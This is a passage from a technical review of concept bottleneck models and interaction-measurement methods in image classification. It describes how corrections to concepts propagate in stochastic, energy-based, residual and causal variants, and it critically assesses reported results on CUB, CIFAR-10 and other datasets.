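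The user therefore has to correct related concepts one at a time. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that halving the classification error took 43 corrections on average in random order, and 12 when the user always corrected the concept whose probability was closest to 0.5. Even 12 corrections per photograph is a lot of work. Several newer models reduce this work by using the dependence between concepts. Dependence, unlike interaction, concerns only which concepts occur together.

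### Conditioning on a correction

For each image, a Stochastic CBM (SCBM) predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept logits, with a mean and a variance for each logit and a covariance for each pair. A positive covariance means that if one logit is higher than predicted, the other probably is too. To classify the image, the model draws 100 sets of logits, turns each into a set of hard scores, and averages the class probabilities that a linear label head computes from them. The hard scores are meant to prevent leakage. Training uses the same concept and class labels as an ordinary CBM, plus a penalty that keeps the number of direct dependencies between concepts small.

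When a user corrects concept A by setting its logit to a′, the standard formulas for a normal distribution give concept B a new mean and variance:

new mean of B = μ_B + (Σ_AB / Σ_AA)(a′ − μ_A)

new variance of B = Σ_BB − Σ_AB² / Σ_AA

Here μ_A and μ_B are the predicted means, Σ_AA and Σ_BB the variances, and Σ_AB the covariance. Suppose the logits for "mostly yellow" and "yellow crown" have means of −1 and −0.5, variances of 1, and a covariance of 0.8. Raising the "mostly yellow" logit by 3, to 2, changes the mean for "yellow crown" to −0.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 1.9 and reduces its variance to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. At the mean logit, the probability of a yellow crown rises from 0.38 to 0.87. With a covariance of 0, it would stay at 0.38, as in an ordinary CBM. For several corrections at once, the formulas use matrices, which avoid double-counting information that two corrections share.

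The covariance describes the uncertainty that remains after the network has processed the image. Wings and tails may match in nearly every bird, but the covariance should be small for a photograph that shows both clearly, because a mistake about the wing then gives little information about the tail.

If a′ is chosen badly, confirming one concept can count as evidence against a related one. Suppose that Koh and colleagues' percentile rule gives a logit of 2 for "true", the model has already predicted 2.5, and the user confirms that the concept is present. The rule then lowers the logit by 0.5 and, with a covariance of 0.8, lowers the related concept's mean by 0.4. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead pick the logits that make the user's answers most probable, as long as they move in the right direction and stay within a 99% confidence region. For a single concept, this allows a change of at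 most 2.58 standard deviations. "Mostly yellow" could then rise only to 1.58, which would put the mean for "yellow crown" at 1.56. The label head still receives a 1 for the corrected concept.

### How well the corrections spread

Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested SCBMs on three datasets. The first has 50,000 synthetic examples with 100 concepts, whose logits they drew using a fixed covariance matrix. The second is CUB, with its 112 attributes. The third is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for which they used 143 concepts generated by GPT-3. They labelled each CIFAR-10 image for each concept by checking whether CLIP matched the image better with the concept or with its negation.

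They compared SCBMs with three other models: a CBM with hard scores, the autoregressive CBM of Havasi and colleagues, and a concept embedding model (CEM). The autoregressive CBM predicts each concept from the image and from the concepts before it in a fixed order. The CEM represents each concept by a vector, so its label head receives more than one number per concept. The table shows class accuracy before any corrections.

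| Model | Synthetic | CUB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 58.4% | 67.7% | 69.7% |
| CEM | 58.0% | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 59.6% | 69.2% | 68.9% |
| SCBM, one covariance matrix | 58.4% | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| SCBM, a matrix for each image | 59.0% | 69.9% | 71.7% |

Modelling dependence thus made little difference to accuracy by itself. But when the researchers corrected concepts one by one, starting with the most uncertain, concept and class accuracy rose faster in the SCBMs than in the other models. This advantage was most useful after only a few corrections. The autoregressive model also improved on the hard CBM, but it matched or overtook the SCBMs only when nearly all concepts had been corrected, and it took 15 times as long to run. When concepts were corrected in random order, accuracy rose more slowly in every model, and the SCBMs stayed ahead. On CIFAR-10, however,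 the first random corrections improved the SCBMs' concept accuracy without a matching gain in class accuracy, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute to noise in CLIP's labels. The comparison is a little unfair to the CEMs, because the researchers trained them without the practice interventions that the original method includes.

The results on CUB are also partly due to its species-level labels, which allow at most 200 combinations of attributes. A few corrections can rule out most species, and the other attributes can then be inferred from the attribute lists of the remaining species. Two attributes may therefore have a high covariance just because they appear on the same species' list, and a correction may raise the score of a feature that the photograph does not show. CIFAR-10 does not have this problem because CLIP labelled each image separately.

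An SCBM also spreads a user's mistakes. A wrong correction changes one concept's score in an ordinary CBM, but in an SCBM it also changes the scores of all correlated concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues leave handling uncertain users to future work.

### Energies for concepts and classes

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, include the class in the joint model. An Energy-Based CBM (ECBM) assigns an energy to every combination of an image x, a list of concepts c and a class y, with a lower energy for a better match:

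E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y).

The class energy measures how well the class matches the image. The concept energy does the same for each concept separately and adds up the results. The global energy measures how well the class and the whole list of concepts match each other. A neural network computes each energy. Xu and colleagues set both λ's to 0.3.

To classify an image, the ECBM starts with graded guesses for the concepts and the class. It keeps its weights fixed and adjusts these guesses step by step to lower the total energy, then rounds the result. After a correction, it keeps the corrected concept fixed and searches over the other concepts and the class. The probability of a combination of concepts and class is proportional to e^(−E), where E is the combination's energy.

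An invented example has two classes, warblers with a yellow breast and belly and sparrows with neither. Both λ's are 1. The image is dark, so each yellow part has an energy of 1. Each mismatch between a concept and the class adds 2, and the class energies are 0.

| Yellow parts | Warbler | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0 |
| Breast only | 3 | 3 |
| Belly only | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 6 |

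The lowest energy is 0, so the model predicts a sparrow without yellow parts. If a user says that the breast is yellow, only the "breast only" and "both" rows remain. The lowest energy is now 2, for a warbler with a yellow breast and belly. This one correction changes both the predicted class and the prediction for the belly, whose probability of being yellow rises from 0.18 to 0.58.

Xu and colleagues say that earlier models miss the "interaction between concepts", giving the example of a correction to "yellow breast" that fails to change "yellow belly". This report calls that relationship dependence, and uses "interaction" for cases where the breast's effect on the class depends on the belly. The invented example has no such interaction. The log-odds of "warbler" equal the sparrow's energy minus the warbler's, which is −4 with no yellow parts, 0 with one and 4 with both, so each yellow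 part adds 4 whether or not the other is present. The belly's score follows the breast's only because both are evidence about the class.

A trained ECBM may also contain real interactions, because its global energy network receives all the concepts together. An analyst could look for them by computing I from the global energies of two classes. Xu and colleagues report different quantities, such as the probability of a concept given the class, given another concept, or given both. For the black-and-white warbler and the first 20 concepts of CUB, their estimates had average errors below 0.01. But with species-level labels, the true probability of each concept given the species is 0 or 1, so knowing another concept cannot change it. The small errors for this species mainly show that the model has learned the species' list of attributes.

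Xu and colleagues also measured how often the models got every concept in an image right. For CelebA, a dataset of photographs of celebrities' faces, they used eight concepts and 256 classes.

| Dataset | Model | All concepts right | Class right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 36.4% | 75.9% |
| CUB | CEM | 39.6% | 79.6% |
| CUB | ECBM | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| CelebA | CBM | 38.1% | 24.6% |
| CelebA | CEM | 45.7% | 33.0% |
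| CelebA | ECBM | 47.8% | 34.3% |
| AwA2 | CBM | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| AwA2 | CEM | 79.6% | 90.8% |
| AwA2 | ECBM | 85.4% | 91.2% |

Species-level labels probably explain much of the large jump to 71.3% on CUB, since a model that identifies the species can get all 112 attributes right at once. On CelebA, where each photograph is annotated individually, the ECBM was only about two points ahead of the CEM.

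After concept corrections, the ECBM had the best concept accuracy on every dataset but lower class accuracy than the CBM and the CEM. Xu and colleagues explain that the class depends strictly on the concepts in those two models, so correcting a few concepts greatly improves class accuracy. In an ECBM, the class energy also links the image directly to the class, and correcting concepts does not change this link. The concepts therefore account for only part of the prediction.

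### Adding dependence to a finished model

Retraining a whole model to capture dependence between concepts may take a lot of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues instead freeze an existing CBM, treat its concept logits as the means of a normal distribution, and train only a small module that predicts the covariances. In a second version, they correct a random 20% of the concepts during training and then compute the loss. They tested both versions on CUB. The area under the correction curve is roughly the class accuracy averaged over the number of corrected concepts, from none to all.

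| Model | Accuracy | Area under the curve | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 67.4% | 0.955 | 2.0 hours |
| SCBM | 65.5% | 0.967 | 2.3 hours |
| Post-hoc SCBM | 68.4% | 0.968 | 12 minutes |
| Post-hoc SCBM, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 3.9 hours |

The 12 minutes are in addition to the two hours for the original CBM, but many users will already have a CBM. All the models in the table with covariances use a single covariance matrix for the whole dataset. With a matrix for each image, the SCBM and the post-hoc SCBM were about equally accurate, at 68.6% and 68.7%. The area also does not show that the quicker post-hoc SCBM lagged behind the SCBM for the first few corrections, which are the ones a user is most likely to make.

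The performance of the version trained with corrections depends heavily on how people make them. Its area of 0.970 comes from correcting the most uncertain concepts first and setting their probabilities almost to 0 or 1. With Koh and colleagues' percentile rule, its area fell to 0.904, well below that of the CBM. With corrections in random order, it scored 0.885, against 0.893 for the CBM.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest their method for cases where a regulator has already approved a CBM, because switching off the covariance module restores the original predictions exactly. They also suggest it for when access to the original data is limited, although training the module still requires images with concept and class labels.

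### Corrections that reach unnamed units

A correction can also spread to the residual channel, which stays fixed in the models that Verghese and colleagues analysed. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) puts the channel's unnamed units, which need no labels, into the same normal distribution as the concepts, so correcting a concept also shifts any unit that covaries with it. Training includes Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, which is computed with the shifted units and penalises wrong classifications after all concepts are corrected.

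The researchers removed most of the concepts from two datasets and gave the model 20 unnamed units. These are the class accuracies before corrections:

| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| SCBM | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| CEM | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual SCBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

Dependence between the listed concepts barely helped the SCBM here, because it could not replace the missing information. With all 112 concepts of CUB, the residual version was only half a point ahead of the SCBM.

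When the researchers corrected all 22 concepts, the residual SCBM exceeded 90% class accuracy. A linear classifier given the true values of those concepts reaches only 84.9%, so the unnamed units must have contributed something. With 500 unnamed units, correcting concepts barely changed class accuracy unless the model was trained with the extra loss, in which case it responded about as well as it did with 20 units.

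It is less clear how much spreading corrections to the unnamed units contributes. Marcou and colleagues vary the loss and the number of units, but they do not compare the model with one whose units stay fixed after a correction. They acknowledge that concepts and units may vary together across images because their means do, yet have little covariance within any one image. A correction would then hardly move the units. On both versions of AwA2, the first corrections made the concept predictions slightly worse overall.

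### Dependence with a direction

Covariance is symmetric, so raindrops and a wet street are equally strong evidence for each other. This works for correcting a description of a photograph, but not for predicting the effect of changing the scene, because wetting a street with a hose does not cause rain.

De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues object in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that SCBMs capture only associations. They also criticise the usual label head, which treats every concept as a direct cause of the class. A model that explains a diagnosis of lung cancer by "smoker" and "cough" might suggest that coughing less would reduce the risk. Their model arranges the concepts and the class in a graph with arrows from causes to effects. It uses the image to compute the variables that have no causes in the graph, and computes every other variable as a weighted sum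 of its direct causes.

Building such a model requires a graph and labels for every variable in it. People can provide both, but De Felice and colleagues also automate the process. A language model proposes concepts and CLIP labels the images, as in the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues. A search algorithm then finds graphs compatible with the correlations in the data. Correlations often don't determine the direction of an arrow, so a language model with access to relevant documents decides whether each undirected link is causal and which way it points. The method queries the model ten times per link and keeps the most frequent answer. Errors in the concept list, CLIP's labels or the language model's answers can end up in a graph that looks like established causal knowledge. Graph CBMs, by contrast, learn relations between concepts during training.

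De Felice and colleagues tested the model on nine datasets, including standard causal networks, bird photographs and chest X-rays. They report that it was as accurate as other networks and that its predictions of concepts further down the graph improved after fewer corrections. But correcting a concept affects only the concepts downstream of it. If a user corrects "wet street", the score for "raindrops" stays the same, even though the correction is evidence about raindrops. An SCBM would update the "raindrops" score as well.

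A separate network recomputes the weights in the sums for every image, so the model is less additive than the sums make it look. Smoking may have a large weight in one image and a small one in another, perhaps because of some other concept, and the equation does not show why. De Felice and colleagues prove that the model can approximate any function whatever the graph, so the graph alone does not guarantee that the model uses the causes as a person would. They claim only to approximate the results of the true causal equations, not to recover the equations themselves.

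### Whether concept vectors reflect known relations

If a network had learned which concepts are related, its concept vectors might be used to spread corrections from one concept to related ones. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, tested whether related concepts have vectors that are close to each other. They took concept activation vectors from TCAV and, from CEMs, each concept's average vector over the images that contain it. For comparison, they built "label vectors", which list the images that contain a concept, so concepts that occur together have similar vectors.

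The simplest dataset contains handwritten digits, with each digit always in its own colour. The vector closest to "2" should therefore be the one for the colour of the 2s. Concepts and their nearest neighbours matched in this way for every concept with TCAV and the label vectors, but for only 87% with CEMs, with large differences between training runs. On CUB and on a dataset of simple generated shapes, the nearest neighbours of a concept changed considerably between runs for both TCAV and CEMs. Small changes to the data had a similar effect.

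Raman and colleagues conclude that these models fail to capture known relations, but this follows only if concepts that occur together should have similar vectors. A network that has to distinguish a black wing from a black tail may need quite different vectors for them, even if they often occur together. The changes between training runs are better evidence of a problem, because a relation that depends on the random seed is unlikely to be a fact about birds. The same paper cites earlier evidence that concept predictions partly depend on correlated concepts rather than the concept itself. A CBM may therefore use a black wing as evidence for a black tail when it first processes an image, yet leave its tail prediction unchanged when a user corrects the wing.

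Their method for spreading corrections does not require retraining. For each concept that the user has not corrected, it finds the most similar corrected concepts and averages their values. If "white wing" and "white body" are the two nearest and both are present, "white tail" becomes 1. If only one is present, "white tail" becomes 0.5. The method discards the model's own prediction for the tail, even if the tail is clearly visible, whereas an SCBM combines its prediction with the correction. It also does badly with very few corrections. For example, after a single correction, every other concept receives the same value as the corrected one, including concepts that cannot occur with it.

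With label vectors, the method improved the accuracy of a CEM on CUB when users had corrected between 20% and 80% of the attribute groups. With TCAV or CEM vectors, it lowered accuracy by up to 10%, so the improvement depends on the quality of the relations. A model trained with label vectors for 50 passes through the data performed better when users made corrections than one trained without them for 100 passes. Building the label vectors requires concept labels for the training images, but no further annotation.

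### Dependence leaves the label head additive

In a model that spreads corrections, dependence between concepts can look like interaction. In the warbler example, we suppose that a linear label head gives "mostly yellow" a weight of 2 and "yellow crown" a weight of 3. For simplicity, we use the probabilities at the mean logits, 0.27 and 0.38. Correcting "mostly yellow" directly adds 2 × 0.73 = 1.46 to the label's score. It also raises the probability of a yellow crown to 0.87, which adds another 1.48, for a total of 2.94.

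Now suppose the user corrects the crown first, again by setting its logit to 2. This raises the probability of "mostly yellow" to 0.73, so correcting "mostly yellow" afterwards adds only 2 × 0.27 = 0.54. Correcting "mostly yellow" therefore adds 2.94 or 0.54 depending on whether the user has already corrected the crown, even though the label head has no interaction and both orders end at the same logit. To measure I in such a model, an analyst has to switch off the spreading of corrections and directly set the scores that enter the label head.

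SCBMs and their post-hoc and residual versions all used linear label heads in these experiments. In the synthetic data of Vandenhirtz and colleagues, the class depends on whether a weighted sum of the concepts exceeds a threshold, so a linear head was sufficient. If the class were instead the exclusive-or of two concepts, a linear head would fail even with correct hard scores and a perfect model of the concepts' joint distribution. An MLP head could succeed, even in a CBM that models no dependence between concepts.

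## Finding interactions in a trained network

An analyst can measure an interaction between two concepts in a label head by switching their scores on and off and comparing the four outputs. An ordinary classifier has no concept scores to set, so the analyst must first divide the image, or the network's activations, into units that can be switched on and off.

### Switching parts on and off

In most methods, the researcher first obtains units without concept labels, for example by cutting the image into patches, grouping similar patches from many images, or factorising activations as *CRAFT* does. She then switches off a subset of the units, perhaps by painting patches grey, and records the logit. After doing this for many subsets, she computes joint effects from the logits, using Harsanyi dividends or one of the interaction indices. The choice of what replaces the missing units affects the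 result, as it does for concept scores.

The procedure doesn't require anyone to suspect an interaction beforehand, but it takes a lot of computation because it tests every subset of the concepts. Twenty concepts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. A network that processes 1,000 images per second would need 17 minutes to test them all for a single photograph, and with 30 concepts it would need 12 days.

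Measuring each pair of concepts with all others absent requires far fewer network outputs than measuring it alongside every subset of the others. For 20 concepts, it takes 211 outputs: one for the empty image, 20 for single concepts and 190 for pairs. But under the rule that an image needs two of three field marks, every pair would have a measured interaction of 1, and the search would miss the change to −1 when the third mark is present. A search therefore needs either a good reason to skip most subsets or evidence that most of them have little effect.

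### Only the neighbours

*Instance-wise or Class-wise?* evaluates fewer subsets by assuming that a piece of an image interacts mainly with its neighbours. Its method, CONE-SHAP (Concept-based Neighbor Shapley), cuts every image of a class three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture both large and small parts. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full image, runs it through the network and records the activations of a late layer. A clustering algorithm then sorts the segments into 20 groups, which serve as the concepts.

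A segment's neighbours are the segments that touch it and the segments of the same image that belong to the same concept. The two wheels of a jeep are therefore neighbours even though they are far apart. For each segment, CONE-SHAP samples five neighbours, removes them in different combinations, and measures how much the logit drops when the segment itself is also removed, with the rest of the image left in place. The segment's score is the average drop, weighted as in the Shapley value. A concept's score for an image is the sum of its segments' scores in that image, and its score for the class is the average score of all its segments.

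According to the paper, each segment requires 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so an image with 80 segments needs about 2,560 outputs, while exact Shapley values would need 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. A theorem limits the approximation's expected error if a segment shares little information with its neighbours. This condition is odd because the approximation leaves out the segments that are *not* neighbours, so one would expect the theorem to require that those matter little.

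The researchers tested the scores on a standard ImageNet network, using 20 random classes. They removed a class's most important concepts from its images, or showed the network only those concepts, and measured its accuracy. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second. ACE, an earlier method, scores the same kind of clusters with TCAV.

| Method | Top concept removed | Top five removed | Only top concept shown | Only top five shown |
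|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 61.0% | 17.9% | 11.6% | 48.6% |
| Removing one segment at a time | 34.6% | 8.4% | 44.4% | 61.4% |
| Shapley values from random samples | 34.5% | 5.9% | 44.6% | 63.4% |
| CONE-SHAP | 34.2% | 4.7% | 46.6% | 67.8% |

CONE-SHAP did best in every column, but most of its lead over ACE does not come from interactions, since removing one segment at a time ignores them and still achieves most of the improvement. Each of the two kinds of neighbours also contributes little individually. After removing the top five concepts, accuracy was 4.9% whether the method left out the touching segments or the segments of the same concept. When showing only those five concepts, accuracy was 66.0% without the touching segments and 66.4% without the segments of the same concept.

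The paper also proposes measuring faithfulness by the correlation between the scores of the top five concepts and the drop in output when each is removed. CONE-SHAP reached 0.95 and ACE 0.45, but removing one segment at a time reached 0.92. Since this measure removes only one concept at a time, it can't show whether a method has captured interactions.

CONE-SHAP takes interactions into account but does not report them. The paper's example is a guitar, whose strings are of little use to the network without the body, because a violin has strings too. The method would still give the strings and the body one score each. The masked images contain information about the interaction, since outputs for every combination of a few segments are enough to compute I for each pair among them, but the method loses this information by averaging. It also never tests a pair of distant segments from different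 concepts, such as a bird's beak and its tail.

### Combinations of patches

Two papers from a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University report the combinations of patches themselves. They interpret the Harsanyi dividend of a set of patches as an AND, an amount the network adds to its output only when every patch in the set is visible.

Such a list is useful only if few of the dividends are large. In the 2021 paper, Ren and colleagues found that 10 to 100 dividends were usually enough to approximate a network's outputs on all masked versions of an input. They tested networks trained on text, tables and images, where the images were handwritten digits and photographs of celebrities. To find a short list, they started with all the dividends and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal worsened the approximation least.

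They also tested whether the largest dividends identify the right combinations when the answer is known. One of their functions is

y = x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆,

where each input is 0 or 1. With all inputs at 1, exactly three sets have a dividend of 1, and these are the three products. On a collection of such functions, the sets with the largest dividends matched the true sets perfectly, while the Shapley interaction index scored 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. For neural networks trained to imitate rules made of ANDs and ORs, the dividends scored 0.97 and 0.98, and the index 0.87 and 0.90. These are good results, although a test built largely from ANDs favours a measure of ANDs.

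Another comparison in the paper is less informative. The dividends reproduced the outputs of networks for tabular data almost without error, and Shapley values did far worse, but a full set of dividends will always reproduce a network's outputs.

More worryingly, pairs of ordinarily trained five-layer networks that differed only in their random starting weights had dividends that overlapped by only 0.25 to 0.40 on three tabular datasets. An overlap of 1 would mean identical dividends. Training on inputs altered to cause mistakes increased the overlap. An interaction found in one network may therefore be absent from another that learned the same task.

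### Why there may be few of them

In the 2023 paper, Ren and colleagues try to prove that most dividends must be small. Write n for the number of patches, and measure each output relative to that of a fully masked image. The proof makes three assumptions:

- Sets with more than M patches have a dividend of zero.
- On average, the output never falls as more patches become visible.
- The average output does not collapse when patches disappear. With m′ patches visible it is at least (m′/m)^p times the average output with m visible, for some constant p.

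A simplified version shows why these assumptions limit the number of interactions. Suppose an image has ten patches, a single visible patch gives an average output of 0.2, and p is 1.5. By the third assumption, the output for the whole image is at most 0.2 × 10^1.5, or about 6.3. The dividends add up to this output, so if none is negative, at most 63 of the 1,023 possible sets of patches can have a dividend of 0.1 or more.

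Negative dividends weaken the argument. If positive and negative dividends cancel so that their sum is only a tenth of their total magnitude, the same output could contain 630 dividends of magnitude 0.1. The actual theorem treats each size of set separately, but its limit on the number of interactions also rises as cancellation increases.

Ren and colleagues checked the assumptions on three language models, using 1,000 sentences with ten selected words in each. The second assumption held for 85% to 90% of the sentences, and p was between about 0.9 and 1.5. They counted a dividend as an interaction if it was at least 5% as large as the strongest one. For a network trained on tabular data about television news, the threshold was 10%.

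| Model | Interactions found | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 184 |
| Network for tabular data | 54 | 229 |

All of these numbers are averages, out of 1,024 possible sets. Sentences that violated the second assumption had more interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but still few compared with the total. The proof therefore covers only some of the cases in which interactions are rare. The first assumption ruled out only one set here, the set of all ten words, because Ren and colleagues set M to 9.

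None of the models in the table classifies images, but the paper also shows that the sizes of the dividends fall off quickly in networks trained on images of handwritten digits and of faces with or without glasses. This is evidence that interactions are sparse in those networks, but not that photographs in general satisfy the assumptions.

The paper also lists cases where interactions are not sparse. If the answer depends on whether the number of ones in a list is odd or even, the effect of each input depends on all the others. A more ordinary exception is a network that detects the sky if at least one of ten patches is blue. In an image where all ten are blue, each of the 1,023 non-empty sets of patches has a dividend of 1 or −1. The 512 positive and 511 negative dividends add up to an output of 1. This rule can be described in a few words, but writing it as a list of ANDs takes every possible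 term. Ren and colleagues suggest treating such a rule as a single concept, but someone has to notice the rule first.

### When a combination has no name

The obvious objection to this work is that a set of patches may not be a concept a person can name. For example, a single patch may contain half an eye and some grass.

The 2021 paper notes that, unlike earlier studies, it defines concepts through interactions between inputs. The 2023 paper sets "cognitive issues" aside and considers only whether a small set of patterns can account for the network's outputs. Even so, both use terms such as "symbolic concepts", and the later paper presents its proof as a possible foundation for explainable AI. The proof supports the claim about outputs but doesn't show whether people can understand the patterns.

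Naming matters beyond readability because a combination of patches applies to only one image. Ren and colleagues point out that the pixels that form a cat's head in one photograph probably mean nothing in a photograph of a bus. Someone has to match patches across images before claiming that a network generally combines eyes and ears. Matching was possible in the motorbike analysis because annotators had already labelled the parts.

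Ren and colleagues also argue that sparse interactions must recur across images, since otherwise the network would contain an enormous number of them. But a network could use a few dozen combinations for one image and different ones for the next, so the argument makes recurrence plausible without proving it. The group's measurements of how often combinations recur are better evidence.

### Small, medium and large contexts

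A related result suggests where to look for interactions. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how the interaction between two patches varies with the number of other patches visible. They call this number, m, the order of the interaction. "Order" has a different meaning in the work on dividends, where an interaction of order five involves five patches. Here an interaction always involves two patches, and order five means that five others are visible.

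The strength of interactions of order m is calculated by averaging I for each pair of patches over many contexts of size m, taking the absolute value, and then averaging over pairs and images. In the two-of-three rule, the interaction between two marks is 1 at order zero and −1 at order one, so both orders have a strength of 1.

The resulting curve was typically U-shaped. Interactions were strong when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the other patches were visible, and much weaker around the middle. Deng and colleagues found this shape in convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on standard photograph collections, and in networks for text, tables and three-dimensional scans. The shape appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and remained until the end of training.

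Their explanation is that medium-sized contexts are too varied to learn from. With 12 patches, each pair has ten others around it. There is one way to show none of them and one way to show all ten, but there are 252 ways to show five. If the training signals from these contexts point in different directions, they largely cancel. Assuming that the signals average to zero, Deng and colleagues prove that the strength of learning at order m is proportional to

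(n − m − 1) / √(number of contexts of size m).

For 12 patches, this gives a strength of 1 at order zero, 0.03 at order five and 0.09 at order ten.

A simpler explanation is that the measure itself produces the curve. If a function gives every masked image a random output, the interaction in each context is a random number centred on zero. The average of 252 such numbers is typically about a sixteenth the size of a single one, so the curve sinks in the middle for this function too. A low value there may mean that the network has few interactions, or that it has many with opposite signs. Taking absolute values before averaging over contexts would help distinguish these cases.

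The close match between theory and measurement doesn't settle the question either. With hundreds of patches, the formula would predict almost no interaction in the middle. To fit the measured curves, Deng and colleagues replace n, the number of patches, with a much smaller number, arguing that networks represent their inputs redundantly.

The training experiments are stronger evidence that the measure captures something real. They used added losses to encourage or suppress interactions in chosen contexts. Networks that favoured interactions in small contexts generalised better and were harder to fool with altered images, while those that favoured large contexts fitted the training data better.

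Searching for interactions at the two ends of the curve also takes the least computation, because each pair has only one empty context and one full one. But this search can miss an interaction that appears in some medium-sized contexts and reverses in others, and whose average there may be zero.

### Which concepts are enough?

Another approach is to find which concepts are enough to keep the network's answer, or which are necessary for it. Huang and Marques-Silva used this idea when they said that "brown" and "hooked beak" together guarantee the answer. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) applies it to concepts inside ordinary networks.

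An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction when all other concepts are kept. A set is minimal if no smaller subset of it has the same effect.

The method needs no concept labels, but it needs a vocabulary, which contained 150 to 300 words in the experiments. CLIP's text encoder turns captions about each word into a vector. A linear map translates the network's activations into CLIP's space, where the method erases the chosen concepts, and another map translates the result back. The rest of the network then makes its prediction. One of the three tested erasure techniques makes the activations perpendicular to every erased concept while keeping the strength of the other concepts fixed. In practice, erasing one concept may also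 alter others, so the effect of erasing two may include the effect of changing a third.

Checking every set would be impossible with 300 concepts, which form 44,850 pairs alone. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original answer, which lets them test a set with one run of the network. This is a strong assumption for studying interactions, because it excludes exclusive-or, where adding a second concept undoes the effect of the first. Canizales and colleagues report evidence for the assumption in their own models, but a search that relies on it isn't designed to find violations.

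The search can still return many sets. For photographs that a standard network correctly classified as cars, one version of the search found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per image. But a few explanations applied to many images. In each of the four cases that the paper analyses in detail, with at least one erasure technique, five or fewer explanations covered all the images. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than larger sets.

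Some of the results are hard to believe as descriptions of what the network detects. "Fairy" was among the most common explanations for satellite images of annual crops, and the combination of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" was among the most common for ships. The paper treats such cases as signs that a network relies on irrelevant concepts. They could also result from poor concept vectors or from errors in the maps between the two spaces, a possibility the paper raises for the network with the least plausible explanations.

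### Why a minimal set can come from a sum

One contrastive explanation for correctly classified deer consists of "rack", presumably meaning antlers, and "industrial". The activations point towards "rack" and away from "industrial". Erasing either concept alone leaves the classification as "deer", but erasing both changes it. The network seems to combine the two.

An additive score can produce exactly this result. Suppose the network answers "deer" when the logit for deer exceeds that of the next-best class, and that its lead is 1. The antlers contribute 0.7 to the lead, and the lack of anything industrial contributes 0.6. These are the leads after each erasure, with invented numbers:

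| | "Industrial" kept | "Industrial" erased |
|---|---|---|
| "Rack" kept | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| "Rack" erased | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Only the last lead is negative, so the network changes its answer only when both concepts are gone. But the interaction I is 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 + (−0.3) = 0, because erasing "rack" lowers the lead by 0.7 whether or not "industrial" is still there. The interaction appears only when a threshold turns each lead into an answer. With 1 for "deer" and 0 for anything else, I becomes 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

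For other images of deer, "forest" by itself is an abductive explanation, meaning that keeping it is enough to keep the answer. Under the assumption of Canizales and colleagues, this explanation can't apply to the same image as the contrastive pair "rack" and "industrial", because erasing the pair while keeping "forest" would not change the answer. A list of explanations for a whole class can therefore mix several ways of reaching the same answer.

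Testing whether "rack" and "industrial" really interact would require little extra work. The search already runs the network with each concept erased and with both erased, so it would only have to record the leads as well as the answers. A value of I far from zero would then be evidence of an interaction, as long as the erasures had no side effects.

### Minimal sets in a layer that only adds

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) gives a real example of minimal sets without interactions. Its method looks for sets of neurons whose values guarantee a linear layer's prediction. To test a set, the method keeps its neurons at their current values and lets every other neuron take whatever value between 0 and 1 is worst for the predicted class. If that class still scores higher than each other class, the set is sufficient. The method starts with all the neurons and removes them one by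 one until removing any other would make the set insufficient.

In the invented cardinal classifier, for example, the logit is 2 for a red wing, plus 3 for a crest, plus 1 for a cone-shaped beak, minus 3. For a bird with all three, the crest and the red wing guarantee a logit of at least 2, whatever the beak, and the crest and the beak guarantee at least 1. The crest alone guarantees only 0, as do the wing and the beak together, and a logit of 0 is not enough for the classifier to predict "cardinal". The classifier therefore has two minimal sufficient sets of two concepts each, even though no concept changes the effect of another.

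Hoarau and colleagues tested the method on photographs of cats, dogs and birds, using a network with 512 neurons before the linear layer. The smallest sets they found had 354 neurons on average, and a faster version of the search gave 372. Removing neurons in arbitrary order left 434. The sets are large partly because the guarantee covers every combination of values for the other neurons, including combinations that no photograph would produce.

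The method calls each neuron a concept, whether or not a person can recognise what activates it. To make the result readable, it draws a heat map of the pixels that activate the selected neurons. A map of 354 of the 512 neurons probably looks much like a map of all of them, and it has the usual weakness of heat maps. The guarantee also applies to a slightly different classifier from the one the researchers first trained, because they replaced its last two layers with a single linear layer.

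### Rules that experts supply

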